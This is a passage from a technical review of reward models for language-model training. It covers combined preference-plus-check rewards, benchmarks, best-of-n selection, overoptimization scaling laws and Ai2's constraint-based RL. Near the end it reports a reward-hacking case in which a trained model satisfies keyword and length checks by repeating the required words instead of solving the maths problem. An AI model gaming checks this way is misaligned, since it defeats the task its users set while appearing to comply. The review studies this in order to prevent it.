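Those ties could still matter. In a hard pair from Tsinghua IFBench, the worse answer might break only a soft constraint, such as by being too formal. Both answers could then get full marks from the constraint check, and ArmoRM would decide between them. ArmoRM might contribute a lot in such cases, or it might choose no better than chance. The experiments establish that adding the checks improves ArmoRM's results, but they can't show whether the checks would do as well without ArmoRM.

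A third limitation is that the competing models date from 2024 and early 2025, and preference models have improved considerably since then.

### A broader and harder benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how far preference models have come. The benchmark, from Ai2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. In most areas the reward system has to pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

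Two of the areas correspond to RewardAgent's checks. For the 475 factuality prompts, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and answers from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models judged each answer independently, and only answers on which both agreed were kept. For the 160 prompts on precise instruction following, they added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" and used short programs to find one answer that met it and three that didn't. They checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't made the good answer worse in other ways.

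The highest-scoring model in the paper is Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model with 8 billion parameters, about the same size as ArmoRM. It scored 84.1% overall and 84.6% on factuality but only 66.3% on precise instruction following, its lowest result in any area. Large general models had similar trouble when they acted as judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 61.9% on precise instruction following, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 41.9% although it scored 82.7% on factuality. (The paper's introduction puts the leading models below 40% on this subset, which no longer fits its own table.)

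These results seem to support adding a constraint check more strongly than adding a factuality check. Preference models can apparently learn to recognize many false statements from their training data. Detecting whether a long answer contains even one letter "u" is a different kind of task, which one line of code can do perfectly.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores, including a new test of RewardAgent. The team, mostly at Alibaba, rebuilt RewardAgent on Qwen3.5-27B, a much stronger language model than GPT-4o mini, and ran it on all of RM-Bench and JudgeBench rather than on selected portions, so the scores in this table can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Skill-RM is the team's own system, a judge that calls checking tools.

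| Reward system | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| RewardAgent on Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 76.3 |
| Skill-RM on Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skill-RM with extra material for each example | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

RewardAgent did slightly better than the plain judge on RewardBench 2, but it was 9.3 points behind on RM-Bench and 14.5 behind on JudgeBench. The team had an interest in its own system, so an independent test would be more convincing. A plausible reason for the result is that the full benchmarks include maths and programming, for which RewardAgent has no checker. If the router selects neither check, the winning answer depends only on ArmoRM, a preference model from 2024, and not on Qwen3.5-27B, a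 much more capable language model. A developer who rebuilt RewardAgent today would therefore have good reason to replace ArmoRM as well as the language model behind the checks.

### Do benchmark scores predict useful rewards?

A reward benchmark is useful only if its scores predict how well a reward system works in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-n selection with 113 reward models. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and each reward model chose the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average results on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Among the benchmark's subsets, factuality had the strongest correlation with those results.

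The correlation was weaker for two of the seven tests, IFEval and PopQA (a set of short factual questions). RewardAgent's two checks measure similar things to these tests, so the 0.87 may overstate how well a benchmark score predicts success at following constraints or recalling facts. The correlation also comes from ordinary reward models and may not hold for a system that adds checks, because checks produce different kinds of errors.

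Training results were harder to predict, because above a certain quality, a better benchmark score made little difference. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the language model to about the level of the DPO version.

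Some high-scoring reward models even did worse than lower-scoring ones, mainly because they had started from a different base model than the language model they were training. An older study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had already found that scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with training results among the top models. A lead of 16 points on a reward benchmark, such as RewardAgent's over ArmoRM, may therefore bring a much smaller gain in training, or none.

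### Judges that call the tools themselves

RewardAgent computes its preference score and its checks separately, then adds the results. In some other systems, the model that gives the score first chooses which tools to use and reads their results. This approach goes back to Themis, which Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) presented in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, more than a year before RewardAgent.

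Themis works in five stages. The model decides whether to use a tool, writes the call, receives the result, explains what the result means for the answer, and produces a score. It can repeat the first three stages to use several tools. For the 1912 answer in the South Pole example, it might search for the date, read "14 December 1911", write that the answer has the wrong year, and give it a low score. The tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google and Wikipedia.

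To train Themis, Li and colleagues added losses for tool use to the Bradley-Terry loss:

total loss = L_RM + α · (Σ_t [L_tool(t) + β · L_observation(t)] + ω · L_rationale).

L_RM is the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores. The other terms are the usual text-prediction losses, which train the model to write each tool call t, predict the tool's result, and write the explanation. α was 1, and β and ω were each 0 or 1 so that the team could switch off a term and measure its effect.

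Li and colleagues built 13,604 training examples and 1,469 test examples, each with a right and a wrong answer. Themis scored the right answer higher in 93.3% of the test pairs, compared with 75.6% for a preference model that started from the same language model but had no tools. Without the explanation term, Themis's accuracy fell to 89.3%. The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation but fell from 72.4% to 64.9% on questions that called for a Google search. Themis therefore had trouble with web search before RewardAgent did. The team also designed the questions around Themis's tools, so the average overstates how much the tools would help on ordinary prompts, many of which don't need a calendar or a weather report.

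The main difference is that in RewardAgent the developer chooses the weight of each check, while in Themis training determines how strongly a wrong date affects the score, and the effect can vary with the question. Learning the effect in training avoids adding numbers on different scales, but a developer can't look up the penalty for a false statement, and there may not be one. Even with the correct date available, Themis could give the 1912 answer a high score because that answer is warmer.

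A later system, *ARM-Thinker*, extends the idea to prompts with images and long documents. Its judge can crop an image to inspect a detail or retrieve a page to verify a quotation. Reinforcement learning trains both the choice of tool and the final judgment. The reported gains average 16.2% on reward benchmarks and 9.6% on tasks that require tools.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, focus on maths. Their verifier checks each solution in two passes. The forward pass starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies every condition in the problem. In both, the model plans its checks, can run Python code, and ends with a verdict of true or false. A solution's score is the probability the model assigns to "true", combined over the two passes. The team first trained the model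 on 15,000 examples of successful checking, then used GRPO on another 50,000, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

This 4-billion-parameter verifier chose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 53.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2. The paper's main claim is this 25.2-point gap, but a general preference model is a weak baseline in maths. Qwen3-4B, the language model the verifier was trained from, scored 72.4% as a plain judge, so the new procedure and training added 6.6 points. Python accounts for only part of that gain, since Zhang and colleagues found that the verifier did clearly better than Qwen3-4B even without it.

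The extra accuracy takes more computation. Checking one solution took 8,349 tokens on average, compared with 2,560 for the plain judge, so choosing among 128 solutions to a single problem uses more than a million tokens. When the system processed many solutions at once, checking one took 323 seconds instead of 119. The verifier also measures only correctness, so a developer who cared about clarity or tone as well would still have to combine its verdict with a preference score.

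Skill-RM covers more kinds of prompt and needs no additional training. Chen and colleagues give an existing language model a folder with a main page of instructions, scoring guides, checklists, programs for testing code or exact answers, and rules for resolving conflicting evidence. The model selects the criteria that apply to a prompt, opens only the materials it needs, and runs any suitable programs. For each criterion, it must record what it observed and whether the answer passed. It then states a decision, from which a simple program extracts the score or the preferred answer.

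For the 1912 answer, the record might show that the year is wrong, the length is within the limit and the word "Norwegian" is present. A developer can add a sentence instructing the model to treat a false statement as more serious than a missing word, although the model might not always follow it. In RewardAgent, that priority depends on how the factuality score is scaled.

Skill-RM improved modestly on a plain judge, averaging 86.2 on the three benchmarks in the last table, compared with 83.9 for the same language model without it. Skywork-Reward-V2, which is less than a third of the size and scores an answer in a single step, averaged 85.6. The 89.1 in the bottom row can't be fairly compared with other systems' scores, because in that test Skill-RM also received material prepared for the individual examples, such as reference answers or lists of constraints.

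Chen and colleagues also gave the plain judge the same help without the procedure. Access to Python left its average almost unchanged, at 83.6, and pasting all the general materials into its prompt lowered it to 81.0. As in RewardAgent's ablation, the gain came from a procedure that specifies when the model should check something and how it should use the result.

Skill-RM's advantage is larger when answers must meet constraints. IF-RewardBench, published in 2026, tests how well a judge ranks several answers by how closely they follow instructions. It scores the ranking with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. A version of Skill-RM with materials for instruction following averaged 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the plain Qwen3.5-27B judge and 0.13 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model that comes close to Skill-RM on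 general benchmarks.

Most of this advantage disappeared in training. Chen and colleagues used Skill-RM as the reward for training a language model and compared the result with VerIF, an earlier system from Peng's group at Tsinghua that used the same training prompts and a similar method but different checks. The model trained with Skill-RM averaged 45.9 on three tests of instruction following, compared with 44.7 for the one trained with VerIF. Both scored 27.6 on Ai2 IFBench, which tests language models on unfamiliar types of constraint.

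## Best-of-n selection and preference training with the combined reward

In reward benchmarks, a system usually chooses between two or four answers, but in best-of-n selection it may have to choose among 32 or more, most of which can be wrong. Even a checker that often makes mistakes can help a great deal in that case.

### How a checker changes the odds

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly in 20% of its attempts, and a checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones pass. Of the 26 answers left, 18 are correct, or about 69%. In general, if c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then

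share of passing answers that are correct = c·t / (c·t + (1 − c)·f).

The preference model then chooses among the answers that passed. The table shows roughly how often its choice would be correct, with and without the checker, under three invented assumptions about its errors.

| Tendency of the preference model | Choosing from all answers | Choosing from passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any given correct answer twice as often as a wrong one | 33% | 82% |
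| Picks correct and wrong answers equally often | 20% | 69% |
| Picks any given wrong answer twice as often as a correct one | 11% | 53% |

In each row, the checker multiplies the odds of a correct choice by nine, the ratio of 90% to 10%. With the checker, even a preference model that leans towards wrong answers would choose correctly slightly more than half the time.

This calculation assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the preference model's. In practice, a confident, well-written falsehood may get a high score from the preference model and also pass a checker that relies on a language model's memory. The wrong answers that pass would then tend to have the highest preference scores, and the gain would be smaller.

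False positives harm best-of-n selection more than false negatives do, because rejecting a correct answer does little harm as long as another correct one passes. If the checker passed only 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the share of correct answers among those that pass would rise from 69% to 96%. If the checker instead passed all of the correct answers rather than 90%, the share would rise only to 71%.

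A checker can still be too strict. The strict maths program that Tao and colleagues tested rejected about nine in ten correct answers. If 20% of answers were correct, a checker with the same error rates would reject all 32 answers to a question nearly half of the time, and the preference model would have to choose without its help. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a remedy for maths in which a language model re-examines only the answers that a matching program has rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

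Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes. With the 90% and 10% rates, all the answers fail about 30% of the time when n is 4, and almost never when n is 32. But a larger n doesn't raise the 69%. Raising it requires a better checker, or a preference model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones among those that pass.

### When more samples stop helping

With a preference model alone, a larger n can eventually make the selected answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models on most of those labels. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored them with the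 gold model. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of this number, the following formula fitted the average gain in gold score:

gain = d · (α − β · d).

Here α sets how quickly selection helps at first, and β sets how quickly the preference model's errors cancel the benefit. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls after that. The team chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results with up to 60,000 answers.

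With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing among 32 answers gives a gain of 1.08. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. Most of the gain in this example comes from the first few dozen answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. The real values of α and β depend on the preference model. In the experiments, larger preference models and more training comparisons both led to higher gold scores.

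Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if a preference score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher preference score always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the preference score rises. The gold score must therefore fall because of another kind of error. One possibility is that the preference model overrates length, because a larger n provides ever longer answers to choose from.

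More training data delays the problem, but the delay grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded each preference model's highest gold score at any n.

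This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest preference model, growth as ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly.

Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

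gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed in selection, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit depends only on the data, and sampling more answers can't raise it. The proof covers systems that learn about the rewards only from comparisons. A checker that looks up a date or counts words adds information that the comparisons may lack, so a combined reward could in principle exceed this limit.

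Neither experiment shows whether the selected answers were true, because the gold standard in both was a preference model. Both also tested preference models without checks, and adding checks doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. If preference scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 32 scores is about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. A check that runs from 0 to 1 adds at most one point. If a developer just adds the check score to the preference score, a larger n makes it more likely that an extreme preference score outweighs a failed check. The risk is greatest with a preference model whose scores vary much more than ArmoRM's.

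### RewardAgent with 32 answers per question

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on factual questions and instruction following, which match its checks. They used 500 short factual questions from TriviaQA and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference. For instruction following, they used IFEval and CELLO, a test of complex instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers to every prompt. At n = 32 the KL divergence is only about 2.5, so the test gives little evidence about what happens with thousands of answers.

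Three systems chose among the answers: ArmoRM alone, the GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent, and the same version with perfect routing, which always ran the factuality check on TriviaQA and the constraint check on the other two. Peng and colleagues report that RewardAgent chose significantly better answers than ArmoRM and that perfect routing improved the results further. They found the same pattern for both language models but show the scores only as graphs.

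The result with GPT-4o is more informative than the one with Llama 3 8B. The evidence for the checks comes from facts stored in GPT-4o mini's weights, which probably hold more trivia than Llama 3 8B's, so part of any gain on Llama's answers may come from this extra information. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o mini. Any gain there may instead occur because judging an answer is easier than producing it, or because GPT-4o mini has stored some facts that GPT-4o gets wrong in some of its attempts.

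A comparison with majority voting would have helped. If 20 of 32 answers name the same person, a developer can pick that name without any reward system. This adds little compute and often works well on questions with short answers, but Peng and colleagues don't list it among the systems they tested. As on the reward benchmarks, they didn't test the checks without ArmoRM.

The paper also leaves out how RewardAgent ranks 32 answers when its factuality check compares only two at a time. Comparing every pair would take 496 comparisons per question. At four language model calls per comparison, 500 questions would need almost a million calls.

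A knockout tournament needs only 31 comparisons, but a single mistake can eliminate a correct answer. If only one of the 32 answers is correct and the check picks it 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of surviving all five rounds. Comparing every other answer with a single reference answer, such as the one ArmoRM scores highest, also takes 31 comparisons and makes the factuality scores easier to compare. However, the check would miss any false claim that an answer shares with the reference.

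For TriviaQA, a developer could avoid most of this work by grouping identical answers. If the 32 answers contain only four different names, six comparisons cover every pair. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so they would need one of the other methods. To repeat the test, another team would need to know which method Peng and colleagues used, since it affects both the amount of computation and the accuracy of the selection.

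### When the checker resembles the test

The IFEval result should be read more cautiously than the TriviaQA result because IFEval and RewardAgent's constraint check both run Python functions to test the constraints in a prompt, while ArmoRM does not. For example, if a prompt forbids commas, both check the response for commas.

When a checker agrees perfectly with a test's own scoring, best-of-n selection finds a passing answer whenever the samples include one. A model that meets all of a prompt's constraints in only 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 32 attempts. If it meets them in 10% of its attempts, the chance is 97%. Large gains on IFEval are therefore possible even if the selected answers are no better in any other respect.

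The improvement on IFEval still shows that GPT-4o mini can turn ordinary requests into working tests often enough to help with selection. Users presumably want answers that meet the constraints they set, such as a 100-word length. But the result can't show that people would prefer RewardAgent's choices overall. Peng and colleagues could have tested this by asking people to compare the selected answers, or by measuring whether answers that meet the constraints are also accurate and relevant.

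The same overlap would affect other benchmarks. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* presents a benchmark of 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, all labeled as correct or incorrect. IFEval is one of its five sources, along with tests of maths, programming and knowledge. IFEval's labels are independent of an ordinary preference model, but if a combined reward includes a constraint checker, its score on those labels partly measures whether that checker agrees with IFEval's own.

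CELLO also computes its scores with a script, so its scoring may also overlap somewhat with RewardAgent's checks. TriviaQA has the least overlap, because its scoring program has the correct answer, while RewardAgent's factuality check has to get it from a model's memory or a search. TriviaQA therefore gives the best evidence of the three tests that a check can improve selection without copying the test's scoring.

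### Tests that include both kinds of signal

The clearest evidence for combining signals in best-of-n selection comes from programming. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compared a learned score alone, test results alone and both together on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A coding system attempted each problem up to 26 times, and each selection method chose one of the proposed code changes. As the number of attempts grew, selection with either signal alone leveled off at about 43% of problems solved. Selection with both reached 51% with 26 attempts.

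Many changes passed the same tests, so the tests often couldn't separate correct changes from incorrect ones. The learned score could, but it sometimes depended more on the system's written reasoning than on its code. The combined method kept only the changes with the highest learned scores, ranked them by test results, and broke ties with the learned score. The learned score therefore played a larger role than ArmoRM probably does in RewardAgent.

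This result doesn't transfer directly to questions of taste. The learned score rated code changes, and the final measure was whether the code worked. A preference reward model also covers tone and clarity, which *R2E-Gym* didn't measure. Still, unlike RewardAgent's experiment, this one compared the combination with each of its parts alone, and the combination beat both by 7 to 8 points.

Research on tool-using judges is less helpful on this question. Zhang and colleagues compared their maths verifier with preference models but don't report combining the two. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a judge for long answers on more than 27,000 synthetic pairs, rewarding both its use of tools and the accuracy of its final choice. The judge did substantially better than existing reward models. Since a single model gathers the evidence and makes the choice, the result doesn't show how much a separate preference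 score would add.

### Training on pairs that RewardAgent selects

Best-of-n selection requires generating and checking many answers for every user question. With DPO, a developer does this work once, while building the training pairs, and the trained model then writes a single answer to each question.

A checker can help even more with pairs, because it improves the rejected answer as well as the chosen one. Suppose the earlier rates of 20%, 90% and 10% apply, and the developer randomly picks a passing answer as the chosen one and a failing answer as the rejected one. About 69% of the chosen answers are correct, and about 97% of the rejected ones are wrong. A correct answer is chosen over a wrong one in 67% of pairs, and the order is reversed in less than 1%. With random picks and no checker, each order would occur in 16% of pairs. In both cases, the remaining pairs contain two correct answers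 or two wrong ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this use on a version of Zephyr 7B, a small open model, that had been fine-tuned only on example answers. They built two sets of training pairs. The UltraFeedback set had four answers to each instruction, written by various language models. For the on-policy set, Zephyr wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions. In both sets, either ArmoRM or the Llama version of RewardAgent scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each instruction became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

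The table also includes the starting model and a model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, which came from GPT-4. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. MT-Bench scores the general quality of chat answers out of 10.

| Source of the training pairs | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
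| None (starting model) | 58.9 | 28.8 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 58.7 | 29.3 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 58.1 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 59.1 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| On-policy, ArmoRM | 58.4 | 30.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| On-policy, RewardAgent | 59.5 | 31.3 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

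With on-policy pairs, RewardAgent beat ArmoRM on all seven tests. The largest differences were 7.6 points on CELLO, 5.5 on IFEval, 4.1 on TruthfulQA and 3.7 on TriviaQA. With UltraFeedback, RewardAgent did better on four tests but slightly worse on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench.

The factuality check seems to have mainly kept Zephyr's TriviaQA score from falling. DPO on the on-policy responses that ArmoRM chose by preference score alone lowered the score from 54.8 to 51.6, perhaps because some of the chosen answers were appealing but false. DPO on the responses that RewardAgent chose with the combined reward gave 55.3, almost the same as before training, so it taught Zephyr few new facts.

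RewardAgent's lead on IFEval also grew because ArmoRM did worse with the on-policy pairs. ArmoRM's result was 5.9 points lower with these pairs than with UltraFeedback, while RewardAgent's was only 1.2 points lower.

One likely reason is that answers from the same model resemble one another. In UltraFeedback, a strong model's answer may be more accurate, follow instructions better and be better written than a weak model's, so ArmoRM and RewardAgent would often rank the same answer first. Eight answers from Zephyr differ less in overall quality, so their main difference may be a wrong date or a missing keyword. The checks also have more answers to choose from, with eight candidates instead of four.

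Training on RewardAgent's on-policy pairs produced better models than training on GPT-4's original labels, but the on-policy pairs also contain different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. When both sets of labels were for UltraFeedback, the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher on CELLO and MT-Bench, which contradicts Peng and colleagues' claim that RewardAgent's pairs consistently produced better models. RewardAgent still did well for a system that runs on models of about 8 billion parameters and costs much less than GPT-4.

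The overlap between checker and test is less of a problem here than in best-of-n selection. No program helps Zephyr choose an answer during the IFEval test, so a higher score means the model itself learned to follow more constraints. The training still rewarded the same kind of behavior that IFEval measures. The gain on MT-Bench, the broadest test of answer quality, was only 0.1. Peng and colleagues report one score per model with no margin of error. With IFEval's 541 prompts, a score near 55% has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

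Training for longer could also change the comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and related methods also get worse when they move too far from where they started, although no separate preference model is involved. Its measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. With d again for the square root of the KL divergence, quality followed

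quality = d · (α − β · ln d),

the same form that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models were also more likely to exaggerate simple features such as length.

A checker could reduce this risk by removing pairs where the chosen answer is longer but wrong. It can't remove the bias from pairs where both answers pass, because the preference score still decides which one is chosen. To measure the effect, a team would have to train on ArmoRM's and RewardAgent's pairs to several values of d and compare where each curve starts to fall.

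## Ai2's constraint training with a preference threshold

RewardAgent starts from a preference score and adds checks to it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) started from constraint checks instead. They found that training language models on these checks alone made the models obey many more constraints but write worse chat answers, so they added a preference model to the reward to limit the decline in chat quality. The team, from Ai2 and the University of Washington, released the paper in July 2025, and it appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

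### A reward for each constraint

The team's method, IF-RLVR, applies RLVR to instruction following. To make a training prompt, they picked a request at random from the data that Ai2 had used to fine-tune its Tülu 3 chat models, then added one to six constraints. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types called IFTrain. An IFTrain constraint might require a palindrome, forbid full stops, or require the answer to start and end with the same word. The team used a list of conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most of the experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

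Every constraint type has its own Python test, which people prepared before training. Unnoticed mistakes are therefore less likely than in the tests that RewardAgent writes for each prompt. The reward for an answer is

V = Σ pass_i · multiplier_i · weight_i, summed over the prompt's constraints.

Here pass_i is 1 if the answer passes test i and 0 if it fails. The paper doesn't give values for the multipliers and weights. If they all equal 1, V is the number of tests passed.

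The main experiments started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Ai2 had already trained on example answers and preference pairs. GRPO sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Training took about 2,000 steps, or one day on eight GPUs.

An answer that passes three of five tests gets more reward than one that passes two, so the model can learn from answers that still break some constraints. This partial credit may help explain why GRPO did better than DPO when Pyatkin and colleagues compared them on the same prompts. For DPO they needed a chosen answer that met every constraint, but the best of the five language models they collected answers from managed this only 26% of the time. Of the prompts that the models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five, so the DPO pairs contained few hard examples. Training Tülu 3 8B DPO on these pairs slightly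 lowered its IFEval score, to 79.7%, while GRPO gave 89.7%.

Models also did better on IFEval, whose prompts have at most three constraints, after training on prompts with up to five or six. The range of numbers in the training constraints mattered too. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

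### A test with unfamiliar constraints

A high IFEval score after this training shows that the model has learned constraint types it practised. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built Ai2 IFBench, with 58 constraint types that appear in neither IFEval nor IFTrain. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, another allows only words whose length is a prime number, and a third requires two statements for every question. Most of the 300 prompts combine one or two such constraints with a request that someone sent to a chatbot. These requests came from an unreleased part of a public collection, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

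Ai2's IFBench gives a model credit for a prompt only if the model meets all the constraints, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page.

When the benchmark came out, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Scores have risen a lot since then, and xAI's Grok 4.3 is first with 83.3% in *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. But in May 2026, Ai2 reported scores of only 54.3% to 58.6% for the leading Claude models, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of general ability.

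### More constraints met, worse chat answers

IF-RLVR raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3 8B DPO from 81.1 to 92.2 and its Ai2 IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables list that score for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.) The training therefore carried over to new constraints. The improvement was largest on constraints about individual words, where the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. On counting constraints it rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

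On AlpacaEval 2, the model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In this benchmark, a language model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. The requests don't include Ai2's added constraints, so the training seems to have changed how the model answers requests in general. Scores fell much less on tests with definite answers, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU.

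Training on checks alone can produce a model that meets many constraints but performs very poorly at chat. The team also applied IF-RLVR to Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model trained to predict text but not to chat. It scored 53.7 on Ai2 IFBench, higher than the Tülu model, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low chat score to the missing chat training, which IF-RLVR did not make up for.

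The team asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each answer served the user's request with the constraints removed. On both IFEval and Ai2 IFBench prompts, the original Tülu model's answers got higher ratings than those from the model trained with IF-RLVR.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, a recipe that obeys the constraint will be hard to cook from. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritize the constraint. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the user asked for both.

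### The answer made of keywords

The paper also reproduces an answer that no user would want. The prompt is a maths problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it took off the price. The user wants to know which price cut gives the highest daily profit. (The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan.) The prompt then adds four constraints:

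- The word "interview" must appear at least five times.
- The answer must have at least 972 words.
- It must include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".
- It must highlight at least six sections.

The model's answer consists of the five required words in bold, repeated over and over. With enough repetition, it passes all four tests without mentioning a price or a profit. This is reward hacking, since the task and the constraints are compatible. A person could write a long solution that uses the word "interview" five times, though it would be odd.

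GRPO can reinforce such an answer quickly. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled answers solve the problem and pass two tests, while one repeats the keywords and passes all four. The average reward is 2.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The repetitive answer gets an advantage of about 3.87, and each correct solution gets about −0.26. Training would make the useless answer much more likely and the 15 useful ones slightly less likely.

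### Adding a preference threshold

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference score S to the reward, but only as a test of whether the score was above 7. The combined reward F is

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
- F = V if V ≤ 0.

An answer that passes at least one check gains 1 point if the preference model scores it above 7 and loses half a point otherwise. An answer that passes no checks gets no preference term. The score comes from Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM*, a reward model built on an earlier version of the same Tülu chat model. The team chose 7 because it was close to the model's average score over a large set of examples.

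The table applies the rule to three possible answers to the flower shop prompt. The preference scores are invented, and each passed test counts as 1 point. The last two columns show the advantages that GRPO would compute if these were the only three answers in the group.

| Answer | Tests passed (V) | Preference score (S) | Combined reward (F) | Advantage, checks alone | Advantage, combined reward |
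|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the keywords | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Solves the problem but is too short | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Solves the problem and ignores all constraints | 0 | 10 | 0 | −1.37 | −1.40 |

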